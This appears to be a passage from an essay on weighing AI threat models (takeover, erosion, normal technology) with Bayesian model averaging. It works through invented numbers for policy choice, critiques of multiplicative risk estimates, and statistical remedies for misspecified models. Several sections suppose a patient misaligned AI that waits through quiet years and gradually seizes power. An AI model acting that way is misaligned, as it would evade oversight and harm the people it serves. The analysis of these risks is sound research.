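P(*k* | E) = P(*k*) × P(E | *k*) ÷ Σ P(*j*) × P(E | *j*), summing over all models *j*

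P(catastrophe | E) = Σ P(*k* | E) × P(catastrophe | *k*, E), summing over all models *k*

The second step penalizes vague models. A model compatible with almost any outcome must spread its probability over all of them, so it assigns little to the one that occurs.

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that averaging leads to the best decisions on average if the process that produced the evidence is among the candidate models. This is because a policy's overall expected loss is the weighted sum of its expected losses under each model. The usual alternative is to pick the most probable model and act as if it were true. In the example, a government that did this would assume that AI is a normal technology and choose Spread, with an expected risk of 7.0% instead of 6.1% under Mix.

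The condition in the proof is hard to meet. If none of the candidate models is true, the weights can still collapse onto one of them, so Reichelt and colleagues prefer to set weights by predictive performance, for instance with a method called stacking.

### The example after some quiet years

Suppose that AI is widely used for some years and no AI system attempts a takeover. Call this evidence E, and suppose that wide use had a 50% chance under every model. We would not expect a takeover attempt under the erosion or normal-technology model, so the likelihood of E is about 0.5 under each.

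Under the takeover model, the likelihood depends on how patient a misaligned system would be, which the model doesn't specify. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it would be impatient, in which case quiet years would have a probability of 5%, and a 20% chance that it would be patient, in which case they would have a probability of 80%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of wide use gives a marginal likelihood of 0.1. These numbers are again invented.

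| Threat model | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.2% |
| Erosion | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 32.6% |
| Normal technology | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 65.2% |
| **Sum** | **1.00** | | **0.46** | **100%** |

With the new weights, the expected risk is 6.1% under Restrict, 4.5% under Mix and 4.1% under Spread, so Spread is now the best policy. The takeover model, at a credence of 2.2%, still accounts for about a fifth of the remaining risk under Spread.

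This calculation skips part of the fourth step, since it leaves the probabilities of catastrophe within each model unchanged. Within the takeover model, E raises the chance that a misaligned system would be patient from 20% to 80%, because patient systems are more likely to produce quiet years. If patient systems are also more dangerous once they act, the 40% risk under Spread should go up. The gap in risk between Spread and Mix under takeover would have to double, from 15 percentage points to 30, for Mix to become the best policy again.

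A second quiet period of the same length would also be much weaker evidence against takeover. Under the updated takeover model, its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65, assuming that a patient AI stays patient. The Bayes factor against takeover would therefore fall from 5 for the first period to about 1.5 for the second.

### Weather models have a record and threat models do not

Researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk have begun to recommend this kind of averaging. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants were close to agreeing that the field should expect to need several models and should not try to merge them into one. One reason is that different questions call for different models. A regulator needs a model that is clear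 near a risk threshold to judge whether an AI system has crossed it, but needs a model that gets the causes right to choose between safeguards.

The other reason is uncertainty about the models themselves. Jackson and colleagues suggest that keeping several models with different assumptions and averaging their results may be the most defensible approach, citing Bayesian model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. In weather forecasting, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. They leave open how to combine the outputs of AI risk models in practice and list this as a research priority. Their scope is also narrower than the choice between takeover, erosion and normal technology, since they cover catastrophic misuse and some loss-of-control risks but set aside labour displacement, which drives the erosion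 model.

The analogy with weather forecasting is weak on the most important point, the source of the weights. Weather forecasters can compare each model's forecasts with the temperatures later recorded at many stations every day, so they soon have thousands of verified forecasts. Suppose two weather models start out equally credible, and one gives, on average, 5% more probability to what actually happens. After 100 independent forecasts, the odds in its favour are about 130 to 1. After a year of daily forecasts, they are above 50 million to 1, so the initial beliefs no longer matter much.

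No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can score threat models in this way. Jackson and colleagues contrast them with flood models, which actuaries can check against flood records. They write that a risk model without such a check cannot be shown to be valid, and that waiting for the outcomes that would validate it would defeat its purpose. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers past events that might be used for comparison, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and argues that none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

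The weights therefore rest mostly on judgement, and in the example small differences in judgement change the policy. A critic who thinks quiet years more probable under takeover might put the likelihood of E at 0.25 instead of 0.1. The credence in takeover would then fall only to 5.3%, and Mix would remain the best policy, at 5.1% against 5.3% for Spread. A government that accepted the original likelihoods but started with 20% credence in takeover would end up at 4.8% and also keep Mix. The evidence lowers the credence in takeover in every case, but the choice of policy still depends on numbers that nobody measured.

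Researchers can test parts of a threat model. In an *uplift study*, for example, they give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better the novices do at a task such as hacking. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results with the figures assumed in a risk model. The comparison would improve a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it would hardly help anyone choose between the takeover and erosion models, which differ in their predictions about whole societies and future AI systems.

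### Uncertain numbers in one chain

A forecaster can be unsure of the numbers in a model (*parameter uncertainty*) or of whether the model has the right parts in the right arrangement (*structural uncertainty*). The patience of a misaligned AI system is a parameter of the takeover model, while the choice between the takeover and erosion models is structural. A very careful analysis of the parameters can still give the wrong answer if the model's structure is wrong.

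Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, analysed parameter uncertainty in a model taken from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into a chain of conditions and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a risk of about 5% by 2070. Bates, a health economist who posted the essay online as Froolow, adapted the chain for a forecasting contest about catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system. The adapted chain assumes that someone builds human-level AI and then has six conditions:

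- There are strong incentives to build capable AI agents.
- Aligning these agents is hard.
- Nobody deliberately gives them the task of destroying humanity.
- Some of them come to seek power in harmful ways.
- Their power grows until humanity has lost control for good.
- This loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Bates asked readers of three online forums for their probabilities, and 42 people responded. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, reasoning that the respondents must have meant "almost certain".

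Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no alien civilizations. For each of the six conditions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The simple mean of the results was about 9.6%, but slightly more than half of them were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. As a typical value, Bates reported the geometric mean of the odds, an average in which a tenfold rise in the odds cancels a tenfold fall. It came to 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

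The typical value is so far below the mean because a low answer can shrink the product by a larger factor than a high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. Because each chain has six chances to include a low answer, most of the products are small.

This arithmetic is correct, but it does not lower the expected loss. If the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the mean answers, however widely the answers vary. A government minimizing expected loss needs that mean. Suppose it thinks the probability of a danger is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. In such situations, the danger will occur 25% of the time. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would lead the government to spend too little on protection.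 Bates defended the geometric mean as a summary but did not insist on it, and thought the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average.

The more damaging objection is that mixing respondents' answers condition by condition treats those answers as independent. If one respondent answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, and the equally weighted average is 47%. Mixing their answers this way lowers the average to 2.6%. The mixture consists mostly of hybrid views that neither of them holds, in which alignment is easy but AI systems readily seize power, or the reverse. People who disagree this much usually have different models of AI, and Bayesian model averaging would keep each model intact and average only the final predictions.

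Bates found some correlation between the survey answers but thought it too weak to change the conclusion. When a reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers together, the typical value rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. For a decision based on expected loss, mixing answers from different respondents had therefore removed almost half of the risk. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk also assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence is laborious, though, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five.

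### Several routes to a catastrophe

Other critics objected to the chain itself. Carlsmith's structure is *conjunctive*, meaning that catastrophe requires every condition to hold. In a *disjunctive* structure, any one of several routes is enough to cause catastrophe. Bates's survey let people be unsure about each link, but the simulation gave no weight to the possibility that the danger isn't a single chain.

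Suppose a chain gives a 5% risk for one AI project, and ten projects each run that risk independently. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The projects would not be independent, because they would share methods and safeguards, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 5% and 40%. Bates concedes in the essay that the model assumes only one such AI is ever built, and that this would be seriously wrong if containing one system did not contain the next.

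Bates checked a shorter chain, merging conditions until four were left. Extremely low results became rarer, but the typical value hardly changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on having exactly six links, but it doesn't test models that aren't chains. Bates found little else in the literature to test. A search for explicit quantitative models of AI risk found eleven, which were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that used the same structure with different numbers.

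One of the critics acknowledged that a purely disjunctive survey would have its own bias, towards high estimates. The critic suggested writing down several structures, giving each a weight, running the analysis separately for each and averaging the results, which is model averaging applied to the structure of the risk. If a forecaster gave equal credence to the single chain and to the ten independent projects, the estimate would be 22.5%, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be about which structure was right.

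### Catastrophe unless a safeguard holds

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They describe four ways this could happen. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. In a comment, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh notes that this reverses the usual debate about AI, in which people start by assuming that humanity survives and look for reasons to expect disaster.

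As in Carlsmith's calculation, the probability of catastrophe is a product, here of the chances that each of four safeguards fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets a risk of 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. Their estimates of each safeguard's chance of failure differ ninefold, so their estimates of the risk differ 6,561-fold. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to get below 5%, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI must be at least 75% confident that its goals or human oversight would prevent disaster.

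Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover thousands of years and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as a failure to survive. The two structures also give different estimates when a forecaster knows nothing and answers 50% to every question. A chain of six conditions then gives one in 64 and four safeguards give one in 16, a fourfold difference that comes only from the number of questions. Omissions also bias the estimate, upward if a safeguard is missing from the list and downward if a route to catastrophe is missing.

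Grossi (2025) works through both problems in *What are the odds?* Grossi thinks people will probably have to use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, oversight that relies on aligned AI fails too. If half of the possible oversight methods are of this kind, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Counting a research ban, which has also failed by that stage, as a third kind of oversight raises the risk to 10.4%.

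This warning is useful, but it doesn't refute the 6.25% figure. Cappelen and colleagues define each probability as conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, so a person who answered 50% after thinking about that condition has already allowed for the overlap. Grossi's correction applies to anyone who answered 50% only because they didn't know, which may well be common.

Grossi's other argument is that the risk could instead be lower, because the list may omit some safeguards. A forecaster might therefore add a catch-all for survival by unknown means. Giving the catch-all a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%, but if it contains four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many unknown safeguards there are, Grossi sees no sensible basis for assigning a number or range to the catch-all, or therefore to the risk. He also doubts that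 the safeguards stay the same while people act on them. A ban that failed after some years might leave humanity with outdated methods of oversight, so the attempt to secure one safeguard would have weakened another.

Because the list of survival stories is incomplete, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggested treating the resulting estimate as an upper bound on the risk and combining it with methods that work from particular routes to catastrophe, which may give a lower bound. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, which works well enough even with an incomplete list. The comparison makes the method seem somewhat more reliable than it is, because everyone has seen many friends miss parties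 but nobody has seen a society live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Jackson and colleagues support Dung's point about lower bounds, reporting from their workshop that models built from selected scenarios may amount to lower bounds. Either bound holds only if the probabilities that go into it are about right.

### What a single average hides

The government's three models put the risk at 25%, 9% and 1.5%, and its original estimate under Mix, 6.1%, is their weighted average. This average is the right number for comparing policies by expected loss, but someone who hears only "6.1%" might picture a world of moderate danger, which none of the three models describes.

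The single figure also doesn't show how much the government could gain by finding out which model is true. If it could learn this before choosing, it would pick Restrict under takeover and Spread otherwise, and its expected risk would be 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.60 × 0.01, or 4.0%. Knowing the true model would therefore reduce expected risk by 2.1 percentage points. Bates similarly recommended that funders spend much more on discovering whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The objections to the 1.6% don't undermine that advice.

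In other cases, the average makes a disagreement look more important than it is. The erosion and normal-technology models differ eightfold over the risk under Spread, but Spread is the best policy under both, followed by Mix and then Restrict. After E, credence in the takeover model is 2.2%. Depending on how the government divided the remaining credence between the other two models, its expected risk under Spread would range from 1.8% to 8.7%, but Spread would always be the best policy. Settling that division would therefore improve the government's estimate of the risk without changing its policy.

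Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy about the level of risk. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still agree on which safeguard does the most good. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an encouraging precedent from California, where 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen, had been deadlocked for decades over disused offshore oil platforms. Once they had an explicit model to argue about, 20 of them agreed on a plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

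Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share a debatable assumption. In the example, the erosion and normal-technology models both favour Spread because both treat concentrated control of AI as harmful. Suppose the government instead expects wide access to intensify competition, and changes the erosion model's risk estimates to 8% under Restrict, 9% under Mix and 12% under Spread. Mix would then be the best policy even after the quiet years, with an average risk of 4.5%, compared with 4.8% for Restrict and 5.4% for Spread.

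## What happens to the weights when every model is wrong

The quiet years lowered the government's credence in takeover from 10% to 2.2%. That calculation assumed that one of the three models exactly describes the process that produced the evidence, but nobody believes that of any threat model.

Statisticians call this situation *misspecification*, meaning that none of the models considered is the process that produced the evidence. It is usual in applied work, according to a review by Jewson (2026), *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Averaging wrong models often does little harm, but it can put nearly all the weight on one of them when the evidence favours none, and the resulting probabilities look just like well-founded ones.

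### Whether the truth is on the list

In a 1994 textbook, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified statistical problems by how the truth relates to the list of models, which they called M. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define the three settings as follows:

- In an *M-closed* problem, the true process is one of the models on the list, but nobody knows which.
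- In an *M-complete* problem, a true model exists outside the list, and the analyst uses the listed models because they are easier to compute with or to explain.
- In an *M-open* problem, the analyst knows that the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down, because she lacks the time, the knowledge or the computing power.

Conventional model averaging assumes an M-closed problem, meaning that the true model is among those listed. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) adds that the usual software builds in this assumption by spreading neutral starting weights over the listed models by default. Choosing between threat models is an M-open problem, meaning that the true model is not on the list.

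By a 10% credence in takeover, the government presumably means something like a 10% chance that the real danger resembles the takeover model more than it resembles the other two. If it meant that the takeover model is right in every detail, 10% would be far too high, and nearly all the credence would belong to the catch-all. The looser meaning is reasonable, but the likelihood then has to cover every world that resembles the takeover model, which is harder to judge than the likelihood under one definite story.

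### The posterior settles on the least wrong model

In 1966 Robert Berk studied what happens to a posterior when the model is wrong and the data keep coming. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later worked out the result in more detail. Under certain conditions, the posterior settles on whichever version of the model is closest to the truth, where closeness means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

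divergence = average of log(true probability of the data ÷ the model's probability of the data)

The divergence is averaged over data from the true process. It is zero for a perfect model and large for a model that makes common events seem improbable. Yao and colleagues state that averaging over a list of models eventually gives all the weight to the one with the smallest divergence. A posterior probability near 100% may therefore mean only that the other models on the list are worse.

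According to Jewson, more data gradually corrects a bad prior but generally does not correct a bad likelihood. Suppose quiet years are equally probable under takeover and under normal technology, but the government believes each one is twice as probable under normal technology. After ten quiet years, it will have multiplied its odds against takeover by 1,024, even though those years were not evidence for either model.

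The closest model can also be a poor guide to the decision. The divergence averages over everything a model predicts, so frequent but unimportant observations can outweigh rare but important ones. Suppose the erosion and normal-technology models both give, on average, 5% more probability than the takeover model to each of 100 independent figures on how fast businesses adopt AI. Credence in takeover would then fall from 10% to below 0.1%. The figures would be good evidence against a takeover model that includes rapid adoption, but hardly any evidence about whether a misaligned system would seize power, which is the part that matters for policy.

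A single observation can also have too much influence. The logarithm in the formula grows without limit as a model's probability for an event approaches zero, and Jewson warns that removing one outlying observation can therefore change the conclusions a great deal. If one version of the takeover model gave a 99.9% chance of an attempt before some date, and no attempt happened by then, the odds on that version would fall about a thousandfold, even if it was wrong only about the timing.

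The weights may not even converge on the closest model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which each observation had an even chance of lying exactly on a flat line or scattering around it. The competing models were curves of varying complexity, and all of them wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was the closest model and had a substantial prior, but as the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves. In one experiment, the average squared error of its predictions was still about three times the best achievable level after 100 observations. The noiseless observations caused the problem, since ordinary Bayesian inference worked well without them.

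### A fair coin and two wrong models

Grünwald and van Ommen also describe a much simpler case. A coin is fair, but the only two models on the list give heads a 20% chance and an 80% chance. They start with equal credence and are equally far from the truth. Each head is four times as probable under the 80% model as under the 20% model, so it multiplies the odds by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters:

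odds in favour of the 80% model = 4^(heads − tails)

Suppose one model gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin is in fact fair. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an observer who started with equal weights on the two models would favor the first by 4¹⁰ to 1, or slightly more than a million to one, and would forecast heads on the next toss with a probability of 80%. If she had ignored the data and kept the weights equal, she would have forecast 50%, which is correct.

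This outcome is common. About 37% of sequences of 100 tosses give odds of a million to one or more for one of the models, and only the 8% with exactly 50 heads leave the observer undecided. Longer sequences tend to give more extreme odds, because the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is about 100, and the odds are about 10⁶⁰ to one. The favoured model can also change. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, note that a model's posterior probability may swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever as data accumulate.

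In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied a milder version with two models of a coin, one giving heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. After 1,000 tosses, 27% of sequences leave both models with a posterior probability between 1% and 99%, but fewer than 1% do after a million tosses.

Exact ties between wrong models are rare in practice, so Yang and Zhu also tested a case where one model is closer to the truth. If a fair coin is tossed and the two models put the chance of heads at 42% and 60%, the posterior probability of the 42% model eventually approaches 1. But after 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of sequences still give the 60% model a posterior probability above 99%. The chance of such a confident mistake exceeds 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

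The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions, because ordinary chance variation then looks like strong evidence for one of them. If both err in the same direction, as with models that predict 40% and 42% heads, the less wrong one dominates without these episodes of false confidence.

### Certainty that did not survive new data

The same thing happens in published research. In 2007 the economists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters compared nine versions of a model that tracks seven economic quantities. Major central banks and finance ministries use models of this kind to analyse policy. One of the nine versions received a posterior probability of 99%, the basic version received 1%, and the others received practically nothing.

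Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, checked how stable that 99% was. They created 1,000 artificial datasets by *bootstrapping*, which here meant drawing stretches of the original data at random, with repetition, and joining them together. They then recalculated the probabilities for each dataset. In 35% of the datasets, one version exceeded 99%, so an analyst would have called the evidence conclusive. But five different versions exceeded 99%, depending on the dataset. Smets and Wouters seem not to have trusted the result much themselves, since they kept using the basic version.

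Oelrich and colleagues found a similar pattern in a brain-imaging study of 25 people listening to speech. The models differed in which of three brain regions receives the sound signal first. One region had a posterior probability of 1.00, to two decimal places, but when they resampled the participants, a noticeable share of the samples gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have faced this problem for longer. Yang and Zhu recall that the first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave its tree of five great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the genetic sequence. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that researchers often print only the lower ones. Some of the 100% probabilities must be wrong, because changing the assumed model of evolution or the choice of species can produce near-certain trees that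 contradict each other.

Yang and Zhu reproduced the problem with simulated gene sequences, for which they knew the true tree. Different positions evolved at different speeds, but the analysis assumed a single speed, so its model was wrong for every candidate tree. The true tree was the least wrong candidate, and the analysis would have chosen it with unlimited data. With 10,000 positions, the analysis still rejected the true tree in 25.0% of datasets and accepted a false one in 16.6%, using a threshold that should have kept errors to about 1%.

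### Whether threat models invite the same overconfidence

To find out when this happens, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much a Bayes factor would vary between datasets that come from the same process. They did this for linear regression, where the mathematics is manageable, and found three conditions that make overconfidence likely:

- The models approximate the truth in very different ways.
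- The models are flexible, and they do not share this flexibility with one another.
- The models underestimate how much the data vary.

How wrong the models are has no direct effect, but very wrong models have more room to differ from each other.

Oelrich and colleagues did not write about AI, so applying their conditions to threat models is an inference. Threat models differ widely, partly because people deliberately pick contrasting scenarios. Some statisticians recommend such contrasts to capture uncertainty, but Oelrich and colleagues think this works only if many intermediate models fill the space between the extremes. A list of three models leaves most of that space empty. But the models must also differ over the evidence that people actually have. A takeover model with a patient AI, the erosion model and the normal-technology model meet this condition only in part for now, because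 they all predict much the same for the next few years.

The condition on flexibility seems to hold. The patience of a misaligned system matters only in the takeover model, and the wage at which a firm replaces its workers matters mainly in the erosion model. An analyst can adjust either number to fit the news without affecting the other model. The penalty for vague models can also be arbitrary. Yao and colleagues give an example in which someone makes the range of values a model allows for one of its numbers ten times wider. The model's predictions hardly change, but its posterior probability falls to roughly a tenth of what it was.

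Underestimated variation is probably the most serious of the three. People tend to count reports about AI as separate evidence even when they come from the same few companies, AI systems and tests. If twenty observations that each double the odds only repeat four independent findings, the combined Bayes factor is 16, not about a million.

In economics and biology, the likelihoods come from explicit formulas and large datasets, and the false certainty comes mainly from chance variation in the data. But people judge the likelihoods of threat models by hand from a few observations, so odds of a million to one between two threat models would more often come from small errors of judgement that all point in one direction and multiply.

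### Giving the evidence less weight

The simplest repair is to raise every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this *tempering* and call the power the learning rate. A power of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

With a power of 0.5, the likelihood of the quiet years rises from 0.1 to 0.32 under takeover and from 0.5 to 0.71 under the other two models. The Bayes factor against takeover falls from 5 to about 2.2, so the weight on takeover is 4.7% instead of 2.2%. The expected risk becomes 6.2% under Restrict, 5.0% under Mix and 5.1% under Spread, so Mix narrowly replaces Spread as the best policy. In this example, Mix is best for any power above 0 and below about 0.57.

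The government has no basis in this example for choosing the power. Grünwald and van Ommen's Safe Bayes method picks the power under which the model would have best predicted each observation from the earlier ones. In one of their simulations, it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. When they let ordinary Bayesian inference choose the power, the results were poor. Jewson lists other methods, including some that choose the power so that a 95% interval would contain the right value in about 95% of repeated samples. All of these methods need many comparable observations, but the government has only one period of quiet years.

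The best policy also depends on whether we apply the power before or after averaging, and both orders are reasonable. The calculation above first averaged over whether a misaligned AI would be patient and then took the square root. Statisticians usually apply the power before averaging over a model's uncertain parameters. That order gives takeover a likelihood of 0.25 and a credence of 3.8%, and Spread is best again.

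A fixed power also only delays false certainty. In the coin example, a power of 0.5 reduces the odds after 100 tosses from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, but after 10,000 tosses they still reach about 10³⁰ to one. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) avoids this with a *coarsened posterior*, which updates each model's weight using the probability the model gives to data *close* to the observed data, rather than to exactly those data as an ordinary posterior does. The method assumes that reality departs slightly from any simple model.

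In one common case, the coarsened posterior is nearly the same as a tempered one whose power shrinks as the data grow. For *n* observations, the power is

1 ÷ (1 + *n*/α)

where the analyst chooses α. However many observations she collects, they never count for more than α observations would under the ordinary rule. The table shows the odds between the two wrong coin models after a typical surplus, with α set to 100.

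| Tosses | Typical surplus | Ordinary odds | Odds with power 0.5 | Coarsened odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 million to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 10³⁰ to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10⁶⁰² to 1 | 10³⁰¹ to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

With enough tosses, the coarsened odds return to about even, which is right for two equally wrong models. An analyst who uses coarsening can still learn about larger effects. Miller and Dunson give an example in which experimenters test whether the chance of success is exactly one half, and allow for errors that shift the result by about 2 percentage points. If flawed data behave as though the chance were 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects one half, but the coarsened one does not. Both reject it if the data behave as though the chance were 56%.

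The main drawback, as Miller and Dunson acknowledge, is that the coarsened posterior stays too vague if the model turns out to be more accurate than expected. The analyst also has to decide in advance how large an error to tolerate. People can apply the idea informally to threat models by describing the evidence in less detail. Someone assessing *AI 2027* could ignore the exact months and check whether events within a few years of its dates roughly matched its story. The model then doesn't lose credence over details its supporters never cared about, but a truly mistaken model also keeps its credence for longer.

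Jewson describes a more radical change that replaces the likelihood with a measure of loss. The analyst lowers her credence in a model according to how much loss its errors caused, instead of how improbable it made the data. This directly addresses the worry that the closest model may be a poor guide to the decision. But the scale of the loss is arbitrary, and doubling it makes the posterior more confident without new evidence, so the analyst has to calibrate the scale.

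### Resampling the data and stacking the models

Huggins and Miller reduce overconfidence by resampling, which Oelrich and colleagues used to expose it. Their *bagged posterior* is the average of the posteriors from many resampled datasets, typically about 100. For the coin that landed heads 55 times in 100 tosses, some resampled datasets contain more tails than heads and strongly favour the 20% model. Averaging over all the resampled datasets lowers the probability of the 80% model from 99.9999% to about 84%.

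Huggins and Miller compare the two methods in a case where one wrong model is clearly better than the other. In large samples, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 experiment in 50. The bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% probability in only about 7 experiments in 100,000. When two models are equally wrong, each model's bagged posterior probability can end up anywhere between 0 and 1 if the resampled datasets are as large as the original, but it settles at one half if they are suitably smaller. Bagging requires extra computation and is slightly too cautious when one of the models is correct. The theory assumes independent observations.

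A single run of quiet years can't be resampled. But a government with more evidence could leave out one group of observations at a time, such as everything from one company or research team, and see whether the favoured model changes. If it does, the combined odds deserve little trust.

*Stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible, without trying to find the true model. Yao and colleagues leave out each observation in turn, have every model predict it from the rest, and choose the weights that give the omitted observations the highest probability under the mixture. For the coin with 55 heads, the best weights are about 58% for the 80% model and 42% for the 20% model, which together forecast heads with a probability of 55%. With more tosses, the weights approach one half each and the forecast approaches the true probability of 50%, whereas ordinary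 averaging would have moved the forecast towards 20% or 80%.

Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight estimates the chance that the next observation comes from a given model, not the chance that the model produced all the data, so it should not be read as a credence. In the coin example, the model biased towards tails gets a weight of 42% even though the coin has no such bias. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to score, a government could stack threat models only on their forecasts of things like adoption, wages or security incidents, and the best weights for those forecasts might be poor ones for the risk of takeover.

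Stacking also has less theoretical support in the M-open setting. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking gives the predictions that minimize expected loss in M-complete problems. The proof does not apply to M-open problems, although other statisticians have used stacking on them with good results.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights should concentrate on one model. Grünwald and van Ommen designed Safe Bayes to make the posterior concentrate near the best model on the list. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that such concentration is the main reason Bayesian averaging predicts badly when the models are wrong, because a mixture can be better than its best member. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Concentration helps a scientist who wants one usable description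 of the world, but a policy depends on forecasts, and the coin example supports Masegosa on forecasts. However, a mixture is better than its members only if their errors offset each other, and nobody knows whether the errors of the takeover and normal-technology models do.

### Adding the missing models

Yao and colleagues would prefer to build one larger model that contains the separate models as special cases, rather than choose weights for them. For the coin, the larger model would allow any chance of heads between 20% and 80%, which solves the problem completely.

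Adding one good model to the list can be enough to correct the false certainty. Suppose the observer gives a fair coin a prior of only 0.1% and divides the rest equally between the two biased models. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the result is almost 5 million times as probable under a fair coin as under the 80% model, and the fair coin's posterior probability is 99.99%. The observer was falsely certain before because leaving the fair coin off the list amounted to giving it a prior of zero.

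Bayes' rule cannot raise the weight of a general catch-all such as "the truth is something else", because the catch-all doesn't give the data a definite probability, as "the coin is fair" does for every sequence of tosses. Someone has to describe the missing model first, and even then people may object to it. Yang and Zhu report that one proposed cure for overconfident evolutionary trees gives some prior probability to a tree in which several species split at the same moment. This works in simulations, but such a tree may not be plausible biologically.

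The most obvious omissions among the threat models are hybrids of takeover and erosion, like the story in *AI 2027*. Suppose the government moves 3 percentage points of its original credence from erosion to a hybrid model, in which the handover is gradual and the AI seizes the remaining power only when nobody can resist. Under this hybrid, quiet years are as probable as under erosion, but each policy has the same risk of catastrophe as under takeover. After the quiet years, the takeover and hybrid models have a combined credence of 5.4%. The expected risk is 5.0% under Mix and 5.2% under Spread, so Mix is the best policy without tempering.

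Larger models have limits too. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that in more complicated problems, filling the gaps between the models is not enough. To learn as fast as they would from a correct model, analysts would need a list that contained every possible mixture of the models on it, which is rarely practical. Jewson adds that even very complex models can be misspecified.

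## The chance that a ruling-out argument is itself mistaken

The models that stay on the list may be misspecified, and an argument for removing a model may also be mistaken. An adviser who argues that takeover is impossible will want the government to give it zero credence, but Cromwell's rule permits that only where logic settles the matter. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much probability should remain when such an argument may be wrong.

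### Probabilities that assume a sound argument

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and report that its probability is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe *if the scientists' argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

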